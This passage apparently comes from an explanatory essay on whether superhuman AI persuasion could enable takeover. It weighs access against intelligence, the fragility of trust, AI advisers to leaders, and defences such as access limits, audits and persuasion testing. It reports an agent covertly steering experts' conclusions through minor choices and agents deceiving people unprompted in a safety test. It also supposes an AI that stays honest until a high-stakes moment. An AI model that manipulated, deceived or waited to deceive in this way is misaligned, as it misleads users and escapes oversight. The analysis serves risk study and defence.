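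The agent had less direct control over the final recommendation. A fifth coin flip decided whether it would favour expanding the programme or ending it, and this shifted recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But the four earlier coin flips predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. That analysis was exploratory and covered only 50 people, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, an agent could influence a conclusion by steering a series of small technical choices that each seem too minor to argue about.

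### Can the first step be the hardest?

An isolated AI can't earn money, recruit a politician or build a public reputation until the technician plugs in the cable. The reply that intelligence can win new channels therefore doesn't explain how the AI would get this first one. Saying that the AI will persuade the technician because it is intelligent assumes that intelligence can overcome human resistance, which is the point in dispute.

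The usual answer is that hardly anyone will build an isolated AI, because training a leading model costs a great deal and a model that nobody consults earns nothing. People connect AI to email and company databases to make it more useful, so a superintelligence would probably begin with many channels open. It might also use them without permission. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 safety test in which agents tried to deceive real people, though nobody had asked them to.

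This answer is persuasive about the systems people use. But it changes the claim, since an AI that starts with a billion users hasn't had to use its intelligence to gain access to them. General access also may not help with a particular aim, as the covert chatbot's few mentions of basic income showed. An AI that helps with spreadsheets would still have to get its user to trust it on other subjects.

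### Trust takes time and can disappear

A human adviser may spend twenty years earning a president's confidence and lose it over one lie. An AI could face the same problem, and running many copies would make it worse. Making many attempts helps an AI find the one person in a hundred who is gullible, but it also raises the risk of exposure. If each attempt at deception has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exposed, an AI that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of being caught at least once. A lie by one copy is also a reason to distrust every copy, whereas people may still trust other human advisers after one lies.

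However, people don't always withdraw their trust when they should. Grok's unprompted remarks about South Africa were public and absurd, and people kept using it. Switching systems takes effort, especially for a company that has built its work around one model. People can also stay because they are attached to a model, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. An AI could also be honest for years and then deceive people once, when the stakes were highest. The technician's employer could stop trusting it afterwards, but the technician would already have plugged in the cable.

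How long it takes people to trust an AI depends on what they are trusting it with. The specialists followed Claude Code's lead within about an hour, on choices where they could have defended either option. Four weeks of warm conversation barely increased reliance. People may need much longer to trust an AI with something like a military decision, and by then others may have noticed what the AI was doing. So time seems a real obstacle to an AI that must act soon, but a weak one to an AI that can spend a few years being useful first.

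### Advisers, rulers and rivals

Human advisers already have their own interests. A military adviser may exaggerate military threats, and an economist may present a political preference as a technical finding. Leaders sometimes trust them too much, but democracies have survived this. Sceptics argue that AI advisers would be much the same and would add a serious new danger only if events moved so fast or became so complicated that leaders had to accept advice they couldn't understand. Developers would also probably constrain what their models say on the most important questions, such as whether the models are safe.

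People who find this too reassuring argue that one AI model might combine roles that a human adviser usually doesn't. It might advise a minister on the economy, summarise the minister's letters, prepare the arguments against its own proposal and advise the ministers of twenty other countries. Its influence could come less from any one piece of advice than from deciding what the minister reads. It could also do harm without one disastrous decision, by shaping many that each look harmless, including which human advisers the minister stops listening to.

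Sceptics may reply that a leader who follows an AI because it is usually right is deferring to a competent adviser rather than being persuaded. Under the broad definition used here, the advice is still persuasion if it changes what the leader does. But the distinction matters in practice, because an AI might gain a great deal of power through deference while being a mediocre debater, and measuring how well it argues would then miss the danger.

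The other common reassurance, that rival AIs will check one another, depends on their making different mistakes. If three independent advisers are each wrong 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. But three copies of one model may all make the same mistakes, in which case the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. When the agent in the expert study wasn't told what to favour, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. A hundred teams using that agent could appear to confirm one another's results only because they had all inherited its preferences.

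Using models from different companies would give more protection, and institutions have other defences, such as courts, elections and rules that require several people to agree. These defences work best when the people involved can think independently. Two keyholders who each consult the same AI before turning their keys are less independent than the rule's designers assumed. Still, the AI would have to persuade both without either discussing the decision with a colleague who didn't use it.

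In December 2026, Linch argued that superhuman persuasion is still worth worrying about because it is important in many of the earliest and most likely ways an AI might take control. He argued that it could also do great harm without a takeover, by leading people to believe false things or fixing their preferences before they had thought them through. He thinks people concerned about AI safety should give persuasion a higher priority than they usually do.

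His essay also contains some evidence for the other side. If AI already matched professionals at most persuasive work, salespeople and marketers would probably have adopted it as quickly as programmers have. As far as Linch can tell, they have adopted it at about the normal rate for office jobs. After news in late 2026 of rapid progress in automating AI research, he also came to think superhuman persuasion was somewhat less likely to arrive first. An AI that could design its own successors might have less need to win people over, because it could gain power by other means.

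### What each view implies for defence

If channels are the bottleneck, the obvious defence is to limit the AI's access to them. This works however clever the AI is, since a system that can't send email can't persuade anyone by email. If intelligence can win channels, the case for limits is just as strong, but the timing matters more. People who depend on a system will resist losing it, so restrictions are easier to impose before release than after a billion people use it daily. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests limiting how much time people spend with AI as well as what AI can reach. However, a less connected AI is also less useful, and a competitor may offer the connected version.

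Auditing what an AI writes can reveal lies and crude propaganda, but it would have missed the problem in the expert study, where the agent could influence people by giving true statements and sound reasons for one of two acceptable choices. An auditor would have to give the system the same decision many times and check whether it kept recommending the same option. Even then, a consistent recommendation might mean only that the option was slightly better.

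Telling people that they are talking to an AI helps when the AI is posing as a person, as in the Zurich experiment on Reddit. It does little against the influence of an AI adviser. The specialists knew that Claude Code was an AI, and in Tomaino's experiments, the AI label made people argue back less. A more specific warning doesn't seem to be enough either. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, reports research in which telling users that an AI was biased made them no better at avoiding its effects.

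Changing how the adviser works may help more than a label. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view before offering their own. An organisation could also decide in advance which judgements people must make unaided and give them time to do so. These measures would sacrifice some of the speed that made the agent attractive. They also rely on the agent to present both sides fairly, which a deceptive superintelligence might only pretend to do. Barnes proposes training separate systems to recognise manipulative content, but this would help only if those systems were trustworthy.

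Companies disagree about whether to test models for persuasive ability before release. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines levels of ability that call for extra precautions. The new level covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments with Gemini 3 Pro measured this kind of ability.

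OpenAI's approach makes more sense if persuasion depends mainly on access, because rules about campaigning limit how people can use the channel. Google DeepMind's makes more sense if a model can use its skill to gain access, because a company would want to know how persuasive the model is before giving it a large audience. A developer can do both, and neither requires much certainty about superintelligence.

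A test of persuasive ability could still measure the wrong thing, since an AI could become an indispensable adviser without coming close to OpenAI's old "Critical" threshold, the ability to convince almost anyone. A useful test would also measure how often experts adopt the model's preferences without noticing, and how attached ordinary users become. It would have to last for weeks. In the AISI trial, people who talked to a warm chatbot just once were no more interested in AI companionship a month later, so a test limited to one conversation would have found no effect.
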